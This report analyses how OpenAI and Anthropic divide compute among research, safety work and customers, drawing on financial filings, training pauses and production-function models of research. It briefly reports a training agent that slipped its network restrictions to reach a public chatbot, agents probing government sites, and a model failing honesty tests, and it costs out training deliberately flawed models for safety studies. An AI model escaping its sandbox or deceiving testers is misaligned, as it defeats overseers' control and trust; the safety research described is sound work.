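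OpenAI says it will not bill customers for its new safety monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Unless the company rents more chips, the computing power will come out of research. OpenAI could reasonably report those chips as an increase in safety compute, but a safety researcher who wanted to run a new experiment would have no more computing power to do it.

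Some safety work seems to have stopped as well. Right after the hack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research clusters wherever the models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one by one. In mid-August, many were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and the company was moving safety and alignment jobs first.

OpenAI hasn't said that customers received any of the idle chips. Its newsletter *Pacing our model development* says only that the pause didn't cover customer products and that some research and training continued. About three weeks later, the company was refusing new subscribers to its $200 plan. Perhaps the big run had started again by then, or safety work and smaller experiments had taken the chips. OpenAI may also have given them to customers and still been unable to meet demand, given how popular Astra was.

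OpenAI paused again after September 20, when an agent in training used a gap in its network restrictions to reach a public chatbot. The company stopped training and testing its newest models and stopped letting them use tools. ChatGPT and the service for developers continued as normal, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the second pause in three months.

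OpenAI decided to start a new run with more safeguards rather than resume the one in which the agent escaped, which is a greater loss than an ordinary interruption. Since the September pause covered tests as well as training, it must also have delayed some safety testing of the new models. OpenAI did not say how it used the chips freed by the pause.

In August, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web. Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it, too, had temporarily paused some advanced training. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams, according to Qianlong. Brockman said OpenAI had put a quarter of its production engineers to work on securing its own systems. Neither company disclosed how many chips it moved.

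These pauses also make a late launch a less reliable sign of a shortage. OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). A few weeks earlier the company had been refusing subscribers for lack of capacity, so an outsider could easily have assumed that a shortage caused the cancellation.

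### Who bore the cost

The table sorts the cases by who lost computing power or access to it. The last column shows how outsiders learned of each loss.

| Who bore the cost | What happened | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | OpenAI stops selling Plus, November 2023 | Altman, on X |
| Customers | Plus subscribers wait a week for GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Altman, on X |
| Customers | OpenAI caps image generation and makes free users wait, March 2025 | Altman, on X |
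| Customers | New demand from developers comes last after GPT-5, August 2025 | Altman, on X |
| Customers | Anthropic sets weekly limits in 2025 and a peak-hour cap in 2026 | Anthropic |
| Customers | Azure gets the GPUs that Microsoft's products and research leave over, late 2025 | Hood, to investors |
| Customers | Google caps Meta's use of Gemini, March 2026 | Financial Times |
| Customers | OpenAI stops selling its $200 plan, September 2026 | OpenAI |
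| Other products | OpenAI delays other features for the image generator, March 2025 | Altman |
| Other products | OpenAI closes the Sora app, April 2026 | OpenAI |
| Exploratory research | Google pauses some projects for about a quarter, 2024 | Dai, after leaving |
| Research of an unknown kind | OpenAI lends research chips to the image generator, March 2025 | Altman and Brockman, later |
| Main training runs | OpenAI stops its newest models' training over safety, August and September 2026 | OpenAI |
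| Safety work | Some safety jobs and tests stop during the same pauses | OpenAI's description of the pauses |

Eight rows of the table describe customers losing out, and two describe researchers who lost chips to a shortage. That ratio is weak evidence of how often each group loses. If outsiders hear about only one research cut in four, the two groups lost equally often, and the share they hear about may be even lower. The rows also count equally whatever the size of the loss, so a week's wait for GPT-4.5 counts as much as a quarter without chips for a whole set of Google projects.

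The two research cases became public in unusual ways. Dai's account of 2024 appeared in May 2026, and only because he had left and was willing to talk. Altman and Brockman volunteered theirs, but the story helped them argue that OpenAI needs far more chips. They would have had less reason to mention a cut that only made the company look disorganized. Safety researchers' losses are at least as hard to see. OpenAI's refusals of compute to its superintelligence safety team became public only around the time the team's leaders left in 2024.

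Executives also have reasons to publicize some shortages that affect customers. Saying "out of GPUs" is an apology, but it also signals to investors that a product is popular. Altman made several of these announcements himself, within days or hours of the problem. Google made no comparable announcement about the Meta cap, which the public learned of from a newspaper.

No lab in these cases stopped a final training run to serve customers. Labs stopped main runs only for safety reasons. This fits with how much a lab loses by interrupting such a run, and with what Dai and McGrath said about Google. But a lab that did slow its next model to keep customers happy would have good reason to keep quiet about it, since rivals would learn that they had time to catch up.

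## Whether research budgets have shrunk or grown

A shortage lasts for days or months, while a lab's accounts cover whole quarters and years. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts suggest that their research budgets have grown a great deal since 2024. It is harder to tell whether research's share of compute has fallen, because the two companies categorize their costs differently and Anthropic's latest results combine the costs of research and of serving customers.

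### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving, which puts research at 74% of the total. The estimate is based on documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections.

The $5 billion is partly a guess. The documents listed $3 billion for training, plus $1 billion for research that OpenAI was *amortizing*, or spreading over several years' accounts. Epoch AI doubled the $1 billion because it assumed OpenAI was spreading the cost over two years. Research's share would be 69% without the doubling, and 77% if OpenAI was spreading the cost over three years.

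Leaving out Microsoft makes a bigger difference. Microsoft owned the data centers that OpenAI used, and it ran OpenAI's models for its own products, such as Copilot, at its own expense. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft may have spent less on this than OpenAI spent on serving. Even if it spent as much, research would have taken 58% of the compute devoted to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's audited accounts, which came out later, are compatible with the estimate. For 2024, they show $7.81 billion for research and development, including salaries, and $2.65 billion for *cost of revenue*, the direct cost of providing what customers buy.

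### Four labs in 2025

Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to reporting by The Information that Epoch AI uses as its measure of research compute. The Information also reported a gross margin of 40%, meaning Anthropic kept 40% of its revenue after paying the direct costs of serving customers. On revenue of $4.5 billion, that implies $2.7 billion for serving. Research would then have taken 60% of a total of $6.8 billion, the same total Epoch AI found for OpenAI a year earlier.

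These were second-hand projections from December 2025, but Anthropic's own figures support the total. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, reports that Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's total therefore implies spending of about $2.4 billion in the last quarter, which is between the roughly $2.0 billion spent in the quarter before and $3.4 billion in the quarter after. The split between research and serving still depends on the reported margin.

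Two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in January 2026 and had to publish more detail. The table compares them with the American labs, but for OpenAI it includes only what the company paid Microsoft.

| Lab and period | Research compute | Serving compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |
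| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, 2025 | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 64% |

Z.ai has the highest share because it had few customers to serve, with revenue of only $27 million in those six months. Anthropic's share was lower, but it spent about 11 times as much as Z.ai on research compute per half-year on average in 2025.

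The OpenAI row for 2025 comes from Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Zitron is a persistent critic of the company, but he worked from audited accounts that the Financial Times verified. He believes that the $10.6 billion OpenAI paid Microsoft under research and development was mostly for training. If so, OpenAI paid Microsoft alone twice as much for research compute as Epoch AI estimates it spent on all research compute in 2024.

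Other estimates of OpenAI's 2025 split give research a smaller share. Epoch AI calls the split roughly even. Sacra puts the cost of inference at $8.4 billion, more than the $7.5 billion total cost of revenue in the audited accounts. Either the two figures use different definitions or OpenAI records some inference costs elsewhere. OpenAI paid Microsoft $527 million under sales and marketing, which might be for free users' compute, but that would explain only part of the gap. Comparing the $10.6 billion for research with Sacra's $8.4 billion for inference gives research 56% of the total, or more if OpenAI also did research on other suppliers' chips.

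Research's share of OpenAI's compute spending probably fell in 2025, from about 74% to between 50% and 64%, but the amount of computing power used for research rose. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work, and estimates that OpenAI's total grew from 386,000 in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025. Taking 74% of the first number and 50% of the second gives 286,000 for research in 2024 and 850,000 in 2025. This calculation is crude because it applies shares of a year's spending to a count of chips, but even with the lowest estimate of research's 2025 share, OpenAI's researchers had about three times as much computing power as the year before.

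### OpenAI's plans and results for 2026

At the start of 2026, OpenAI expected research's share to recover. It planned to spend $32 billion on training that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which draws on The Information. Sacra puts projected inference spending at $14.1 billion, so training would have taken 69% of the combined total. Through 2030, training was expected to take nearly $440 billion of $665 billion, or 66%.

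OpenAI's recent record is a reason to treat its plans with caution. Its inference costs quadrupled in 2025, partly because demand exceeded its forecast and it had to buy expensive capacity at short notice. Its gross margin was 33%, against a target of 46%. On revenue of $13.1 billion, that 13-point shortfall is about $1.7 billion. The reporting doesn't show whether any of that money came out of the research budget or whether investors covered it.

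OpenAI has since given investors even less detail. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. Together, these figures imply costs of about $20.9 billion in three months, compared with $34 billion in all of 2025. OpenAI's costs were about twice its revenue, so it has not been paying for its research out of what customers bring in. But the $20.9 billion also covers salaries, marketing and running models for customers, and OpenAI hasn't published the breakdown.

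### Anthropic's single line

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). OpenAI's accounts list compute for research and compute for customers separately, while Anthropic's figure combines them. Sacra points out that comparing that figure with revenue therefore does not establish a gross margin, which an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* had named as the main thing to look for in the filing.

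The single line is compatible with very different research budgets. The percentages in the first column below are an illustration, not estimates of Anthropic's costs:

| If serving cost this share of revenue | Serving | Left for research and everything else | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $6.5 billion | $2.4 billion | 27% |
| 30% | $4.9 billion | $4.1 billion | 45% |
| 15% | $2.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 73% |

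A reader who saw only the combined line could conclude either that customer use had cut research to about a quarter of Anthropic's compute or that research was better resourced than ever.

Other details in the prospectus narrow the range. In Downing's reading, serving customers took less than a third of the compute bill, and research took most of the rest. Gan's figure of at least 73% for uses other than serving paying customers corresponds to the last row. At that share, serving those customers would have cost at most 15 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with the 60 cents that Epoch AI's figures imply for 2025.

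A fall this steep may mean that the two figures measure different things, perhaps because only one counts free users. But *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's total compute costs, including research, did fall sharply, from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

Downing's reading is enough to show that spending on research compute grew. If serving took a third of the bill and research barely half of the remainder, research compute cost about $3.0 billion in six months, compared with Anthropic's 2025 average of $2.05 billion per six months. The true figure is probably a good deal higher, and may be close to three times the 2025 average. Research's share of the bill could have risen or fallen, since the same reading allows anything from about a third to more than 70%.

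### The quarter when revenue outran compute

A half-year total can hide a bad quarter. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026, but its compute bill rose by only 64%. The third-quarter results, which the company added in November, show the reverse. Revenue grew by 47% and the compute bill by 78%. The last two columns below apply two of the invented serving costs to each quarter:

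| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Left if serving cost 30% of revenue | Left if serving cost 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $2.0 billion (58%) | $2.7 billion (79%) |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.1 billion (38%) | $3.8 billion (69%) |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $4.8 billion (48%) | $7.3 billion (74%) |

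In both columns, the share left for research and other uses falls in the second quarter and partly recovers in the third. The dollar amount never falls, though with serving costs at 30% of revenue it barely rises in the second quarter. If serving cost more than about 32% of revenue, Anthropic had less money left for everything else in the second quarter than in the first.

Other evidence also points to a shortage that spring, when Anthropic capped its subscribers' use at peak hours and rented Colossus 1. If Gan is right that serving paying customers cost 15 cents or less per dollar of revenue, researchers got a smaller share that spring but no less money. The calculation assumes that this cost was the same in every quarter. It probably wasn't, because the company was changing both its models and its suppliers.

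### What the money buys

Anthropic's compute bill for the first nine months of 2026 was 4.3 times its bill for the same months in 2025. Over a longer period, Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that spending grew about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These figures are in dollars, and the amount of computing power a dollar buys has both risen and fallen.

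AI labs' computing power mostly grew through 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, faster than its electrical capacity, because newer chips did more with the same electricity. Rents for chips have since risen. Epoch AI assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per hour for an H100 chip when it estimated OpenAI's 2024 training costs. In late November 2026, an H200, a version of the same chip with more memory, rented for $6.53 per hour, even after a fall. A billion dollars would have rented 500 million H100-hours at $2 each, but only about 153 million H200-hours at the November price. A research team whose budget had tripled would therefore have had slightly fewer hours. Labs with long contracts are partly protected from the higher rents.

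Anthropic lost some of that protection in the third quarter, when costlier short-term compute made up $5.0 billion, or about half, of its bill. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company gave this as a main reason for its operating loss, along with $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. Anthropic didn't publish the premium it paid. If short-term compute cost 50% more than compute under long contracts, the $5.0 billion bought only what $3.3 billion would normally buy. At contract prices, the bill would have grown by 48% from the second quarter instead of 78%, assuming the second quarter included no such purchases. Revenue also grew by almost exactly 48%, so the recovery in the third-quarter row above could be largely due to higher prices.

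Revenue is also an unsteady measure of how much customers use. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. When a lab charges less for the same answers, the cost of serving them takes up a larger share of its revenue, even if it uses no more chips.

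A lab can meet a surge in demand without taking chips from its researchers if it can buy extra capacity. OpenAI bought extra capacity at high prices in 2025, as did Anthropic in 2026. Such purchases lower profits first, and may affect researchers later if they leave less money for the next contract.

### Commitments through 2045

Sacra reports that Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in purchase commitments and leases. About half, $447.5 billion, falls due before 2031, and nearly all of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. Google's cloud business is to receive about $121.3 billion.

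Under the schedule, Anthropic owes about $70 billion in the year after September 2026, up from a spending rate of about $39 billion a year in the third quarter. Unless prices rise by nearly 80%, it will have more compute to divide. From then until the end of 2030, the commitments average roughly $116 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, so revenue has to grow by about 70% to cover these commitments. If demand slowed, researchers might briefly have plenty of chips, as in Amodei's example of a lab that overestimates demand, until the company had to sublet them or default.

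Lenders have taken some of that risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind one of Anthropic's expansion plans, much of it arranged before the company's revenue took off. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy TPU systems that Anthropic promised to lease for five years, and about $15.2 billion for five data centers. Anthropic didn't have to raise that money itself. The chip company Broadcom agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest part of the debt backed by Broadcom pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without that backing pays 8.5%.

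This complicates the argument that customers pay for research. The lenders put up money before the customers arrived, so a lab can get research compute before it has revenue. But they were lending against lease payments, and they are unlikely to have expected a lab without customers to keep making those payments for five years.

OpenAI's long-term figures are harder to compare, because they cover different periods and perhaps different things:

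| When | OpenAI's figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $1.4 trillion | computing deals over eight years |
| February 2026 | about $600 billion | compute target through 2030 |
| Early 2026 | $665 billion | training and running models through 2030 |
| July 2026 | about $856 billion | computing power and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |

The July figure of $856 billion comes from a presentation for a computing deal. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, notes that part of the increase since February may come from a wider definition. If the July total covers the same things as the $665 billion, OpenAI added $191 billion to its plans in a few months, an increase of more than a quarter. If all of that went to customers, researchers would get the amount they already expected, and training's share would fall from 66% to 51%. If it all went to training,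 researchers would get over 40% more, and training's share would rise to 74%.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also planned to spend almost $100 billion on backup capacity for unforeseen demand "from future products and research," but the description does not indicate who would get that capacity first. In the same article, a company spokesman said that "every dollar we invest in AI infrastructure" goes to serving the people and businesses who rely on ChatGPT. OpenAI paid Microsoft more for research than for serving that year, so he presumably meant that research eventually serves customers. A company that describes its spending this way has little reason to publish the split between research and serving.

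### What would settle it

Research budgets have grown at both OpenAI and Anthropic, even with customers competing for computing power. OpenAI's spending on research compute at least doubled between 2024 and 2025, and the compute itself, measured in chips, roughly tripled. The size of Anthropic's increase is uncertain. The evidence that customers are squeezing research's share of compute is stronger at OpenAI, where that share fell, than at Anthropic, where it may have risen.

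These figures don't rule out the milder claim that researchers would have had more compute if customers had wanted less. The episodes that researchers complain about are too short to show up in annual accounts. If OpenAI moved a fifth of its research chips to the image generator for two weeks in March 2025, researchers lost less than 1% of their compute for the year. A growing total also doesn't show how a lab divides its compute between experiments and final training runs. None of these figures covers Google, the source of the most detailed complaints.

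The missing figure is the amount of compute research received each quarter, measured in chip-hours or operations instead of dollars. Gross margin would be a useful substitute because it would show the cost of serving users, and so what was left. But it would still mix changes in price with changes in quantity, and it might or might not include the cost of serving free users.

The labs must already have something close to this figure, because both OpenAI and Anthropic now report their profitability with and without training costs, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). For Anthropic, the figures for the first two quarters of 2026 would be the most revealing to publish, since its revenue grew more than twice as fast as its compute bill in that period.

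## How much research and safety work depend on compute

Halving the number of chips researchers have doesn't necessarily halve the research they can do, because they can plan experiments more carefully, test ideas on smaller models or spend longer on results they already have. But some questions can only be answered by large experiments, and a shortage of chips does the most harm to that research.

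### How far labor can replace experiments

Economists study this kind of problem with a *production function*, a formula for how much output a mix of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a common one to describe AI research:

*F* = [γ*K*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ)*L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

*F* is research effort, *K* is research compute and *L* is labor, human or automated. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labor. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily compute and labor can replace each other. If σ is 0, research needs both in fixed proportion, so extra researchers are useless without extra chips. Economists call the two complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. If σ is 1, the formula divides by zero, so its limit, *K*<sup>γ</sup>*L*<sup>1−γ</sup>,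 replaces it.

Suppose a lab starts with one unit each of compute and labor, weighted equally, then halves its compute and keeps all its staff. If σ is 1, effort falls by about 29%, to the square root of one-half (about 0.71). If neither input can replace the other, effort falls by 50%.

| Elasticity σ | Effort lost when compute falls by half | Effort lost when compute falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|
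| 0 (no replacement possible) | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% |
| 1 | 29% | 68% |
| 2.58 | 27% | 54% |
| unlimited (perfect replacement) | 25% | 45% |

If a team's compute is halved, the elasticity matters surprisingly little unless it is close to zero. It matters much more if a team loses nearly all its chips, as some teams at Google did in 2024.

The equal weights are only a convenience. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a lab spends its research budget efficiently, the weight on each input matches its share of the spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion of its $7.81 billion research and development budget on compute in 2024. That puts the weight on compute at 0.64. With σ at 1, halving the compute would then reduce research effort by 36%, instead of 29% with equal weights.

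However, losing some effort may slow progress by a smaller percentage. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the speed at which algorithms improve depends on effort raised to a power λ, which is at most 1 because people working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. If λ were 0.5, a 29% loss of effort would slow improvement by 16%.

The formula also applies best to a lab that has had time to adjust. When OpenAI borrowed research chips for its image generator, the researchers had little time to redesign their experiments. In a brief shortage, the elasticity is probably closer to zero, and more of the staff's time goes to waste.

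### What labs' past spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from choices made by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. They wanted to know whether AI that does research could keep speeding up its own development without more chips, but their estimates are also relevant to what researchers lose when chips go to customers.

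The method relies on the price of compute relative to researchers' wages, which fell sharply over those years. A lab that can substitute compute for researchers should respond by using more compute per researcher. If the relative price halves, a lab with σ at 1 doubles its compute per researcher and divides its spending between the two as before. With σ at 2.58, it uses six times as much compute per researcher.

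The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 2.58, which would make them strong substitutes. The second is −0.10. In theory the elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other.

The first estimate treats operations as the input, while the second uses the number of experiments a lab could run near the size of its largest models, on the theory that small experiments don't reveal enough. The formula for the second is *xK*/*T*, where *T* is the compute used to train the lab's models that year and *x* reflects how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If they can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth the size, *x* is 1,000.

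Compute has become cheaper per operation but more expensive per experiment at the scale of the largest models. If the price of an operation halves while the largest model needs eight times as many operations, an experiment at that scale costs four times as much. Labs spent a growing share of their research money on compute, and the likely explanation depends on which price is used. If compute is priced per operation, its share grew as it became cheaper, which suggests that labs could use it in place of other research inputs. Pricing it per experiment suggests the opposite, because labs spent a larger share on compute even as it became more expensive.

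The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every lab and every year. Getting the ratio wrong would do no harm if the true ratio were constant. But a fixed ratio also means that every lab could run the same number of large experiments every year, apart from differences in *x*, which makes it hard to estimate how labs trade experiments against staff. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

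The first estimate falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe their results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1 rather than above it, and with a standard error of 0.10, the true value could easily be 1. The second estimate stays near or below zero in every version.

By September 2026 the question was still open. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs give teams random amounts of labor and compute and measure the effect on progress. Because that would be expensive, they also suggest varying AI labor instead of human labor. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence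 explosion debate needs experiments*, also argue that the debate rests on shaky data and that experiments would help most. Labs already run a crude version of the experiment with compute whenever a launch takes chips from some teams and not others, although managers choose the teams, so the assignment isn't random.

Uncertainty about σ, which measures how easily labor can substitute for compute, matters more for forecasts than for a manager with a shortage this month. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case in which σ is about 0.83 and unlimited AI labor would speed up software progress about 30-fold with no extra compute. If σ were 0.5, with equal weights on compute and labor, the limit would be twofold. Yet halving compute would reduce research effort by similar amounts in both cases, 30% with the higher σ and 33% with the lower.

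Estimates of how much progress each unit of research effort produces come from years when compute was growing very fast. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore have come from the extra chips, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). If so, the estimates are too optimistic about what people or agents could achieve with the chips they have.

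### When small experiments mislead

How much compute research needs depends heavily on whether an idea that works on a small model also works on a large one. If it does, a researcher with few chips can still make discoveries, and a lab can test the best ones later. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson treats whether ideas carry over from small models to large ones as a central question in the debate about self-improving AI.

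There is some evidence that model size matters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help larger models more. A researcher who tried one of these on a small model might see almost no benefit and drop it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the efficiency of *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for frontier models. Over three years, those rates compound to a 3.4-fold gain for small models and a nearly 16-fold gain for frontier models.

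This supports Whitfill and Wu's second version, though it doesn't show that every useful experiment has to be large. A lab can try a hundred ideas on small models, the best ten on medium ones and the best two near full size. Losing chips at the last stage would delay ideas that had already passed the earlier ones. The small experiments are also the easiest to interrupt, so a shortage may leave the lab with fewer ideas to test later.

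### Experiments and final runs

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with the rest going to work that didn't directly produce a released model. Cunningham and colleagues cite this estimate, along with similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the final training runs from outside OpenAI. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Combining the low ends of these ranges gives about $130 million, and combining the high ends gives about $1.2 billion, or 3% to 24% of the $5 billion research total. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show that the 10% estimate for final runs is rough. That estimate covers only models that OpenAI released or announced by the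 end of March 2025, so the other 90% includes trial runs for those models and any training of models released later or not at all. The share available for testing unfashionable ideas would therefore have been much less than 90%.

Even so, the estimate helps explain why researchers feel a shortage. A lab might have 100 units of research compute and use 10 of them for final runs. If customers need 20 units and the lab protects its final runs, the other work falls from 90 units to 70, a cut of 22%. The cut would be 20% if all research shared it equally, so protecting the final runs makes little difference to other researchers over a whole year. But a run that uses 10% of the year's research compute in four months takes up 30% of the research compute available during those months. This fits Andrew Dai's complaint that the pool for individual researchers shrinks when Google trains a large model.

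The 2024 split may be out of date. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, and its researchers now use a lot of compute in a way that hardly existed in 2024.

### Agents as researchers

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, valued at the prices OpenAI charges developers, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That would come to $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days. In mid-August, the median was just over $600 a day and the top tenth of users were above $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Median use therefore roughly quadrupled in about two months, which fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users now reach $23,000 a day.

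List prices overstate what OpenAI pays to run the agents. $2,400 would rent 11 B200 chips around the clock at late-November rates, and the agents probably use fewer. When customers are waiting for capacity, though, the list price fairly measures the opportunity cost, because OpenAI could have sold them the same work.

In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. They finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though part of that improvement may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Staff also complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgment. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's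 agent Codex had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The share of research compute that the agents use is harder to determine. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July that the share going to internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it could still have been small in July.

Cutting compute slows research more when a team relies on AI agents, because the team loses labor as well as experiments. If agents supply half the labor, halving all the compute removes a quarter of the labor and half the experiments. In the formula with equal weights and σ at 1, effort then falls by 39%, compared with 29% when humans supply all the labor. If agents did all the research, halving the compute would halve both inputs, and effort would fall by 50% whatever the elasticity.

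Cheap labor makes the shortage of experiments more obvious. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown, so the record doesn't show that agents can make up for a lack of compute.

The best evidence that extra AI labor speeds up research comes from Anthropic. The Rundown AI reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought help from AI explained most of the increase. The finding doesn't show whether extra labor would help without more experiments, because Anthropic was also buying much more compute at the time and METR had no way to hold compute constant.

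Labs still seem to need more people or chips to keep speeding up progress. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would accelerate on its own if each one-point gain on a broad index of AI ability made research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point actually makes research 9% more productive, and that this figure is rising.

### What each kind of safety work needs

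Someone proving a theorem about when an AI system would accept shutdown needs almost no chips. Training and testing large models can take millions of chip-hours, and monitoring a model takes chips for as long as it runs.

A rough calculation shows the range. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, and running a finished model takes about two. An H200 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The table assumes that it reaches 40% of that speed in training and other work that processes text in bulk, but 10% when generating text, because memory slows that work down. It prices each chip at $6.53 an hour, the rental rate in late November. The model has 100 billion weights in every row except the first.

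| Safety work | Chip-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens | 83 | $540 |
| Give a finished model a flaw, by training it on 100 million more tokens | 42 | $270 |
| Train a flawed model from the beginning on 10 trillion tokens | 4.2 million | $27 million |
| Analyze one of its 100 layers, using 1 billion tokens | 220 | $1,450 |
| Analyze all 100 layers | 8,500 | $55,000 |
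| Test a model in 10,000 short chats of 2,000 tokens | 11 | $73 |
| Test it as an agent on 10,000 tasks of 1 million tokens | 5,600 | $36,000 |

These costs are for one attempt, and most studies need many. A frontier model with a trillion weights could cost ten times as much, though many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces the difference.

Researchers train models with deliberate flaws to test whether their methods would catch real ones. Adding a flaw to a finished model takes little compute, but the result may not resemble a model that became deceptive during its original training. Reproducing such a model more faithfully can take 100,000 times as much compute. Safety teams are unlikely to get that much often, but they can still learn something useful from adding flaws to finished models.

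Testing the flawed models can cost more than making them. Making fifty versions at $270 each costs about $14,000, while putting each one through 10,000 long agent tasks would cost $1.8 million. Chatbot tests were cheap because the conversations were short, but as labs sell agents that work for hours, realistic tests take hours too.

*Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a model. The estimate for analyzing a layer assumes that researchers train a second network with 20 billion weights to separate the layer's activity into a million recognizable features. Storage and network speed may be a bigger problem than chips, because recording the activity of all 100 layers over a billion tokens would fill about two petabytes.

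Automated safety research costs as much as other automated research. If 20 safety researchers used agents at the median OpenAI rate, their usage would cost about $12 million a year at list prices, not including experiments. A lab that gives its capabilities teams unlimited agents and its safety team a fixed allowance could widen the gap between them without reducing any team's share of chips.

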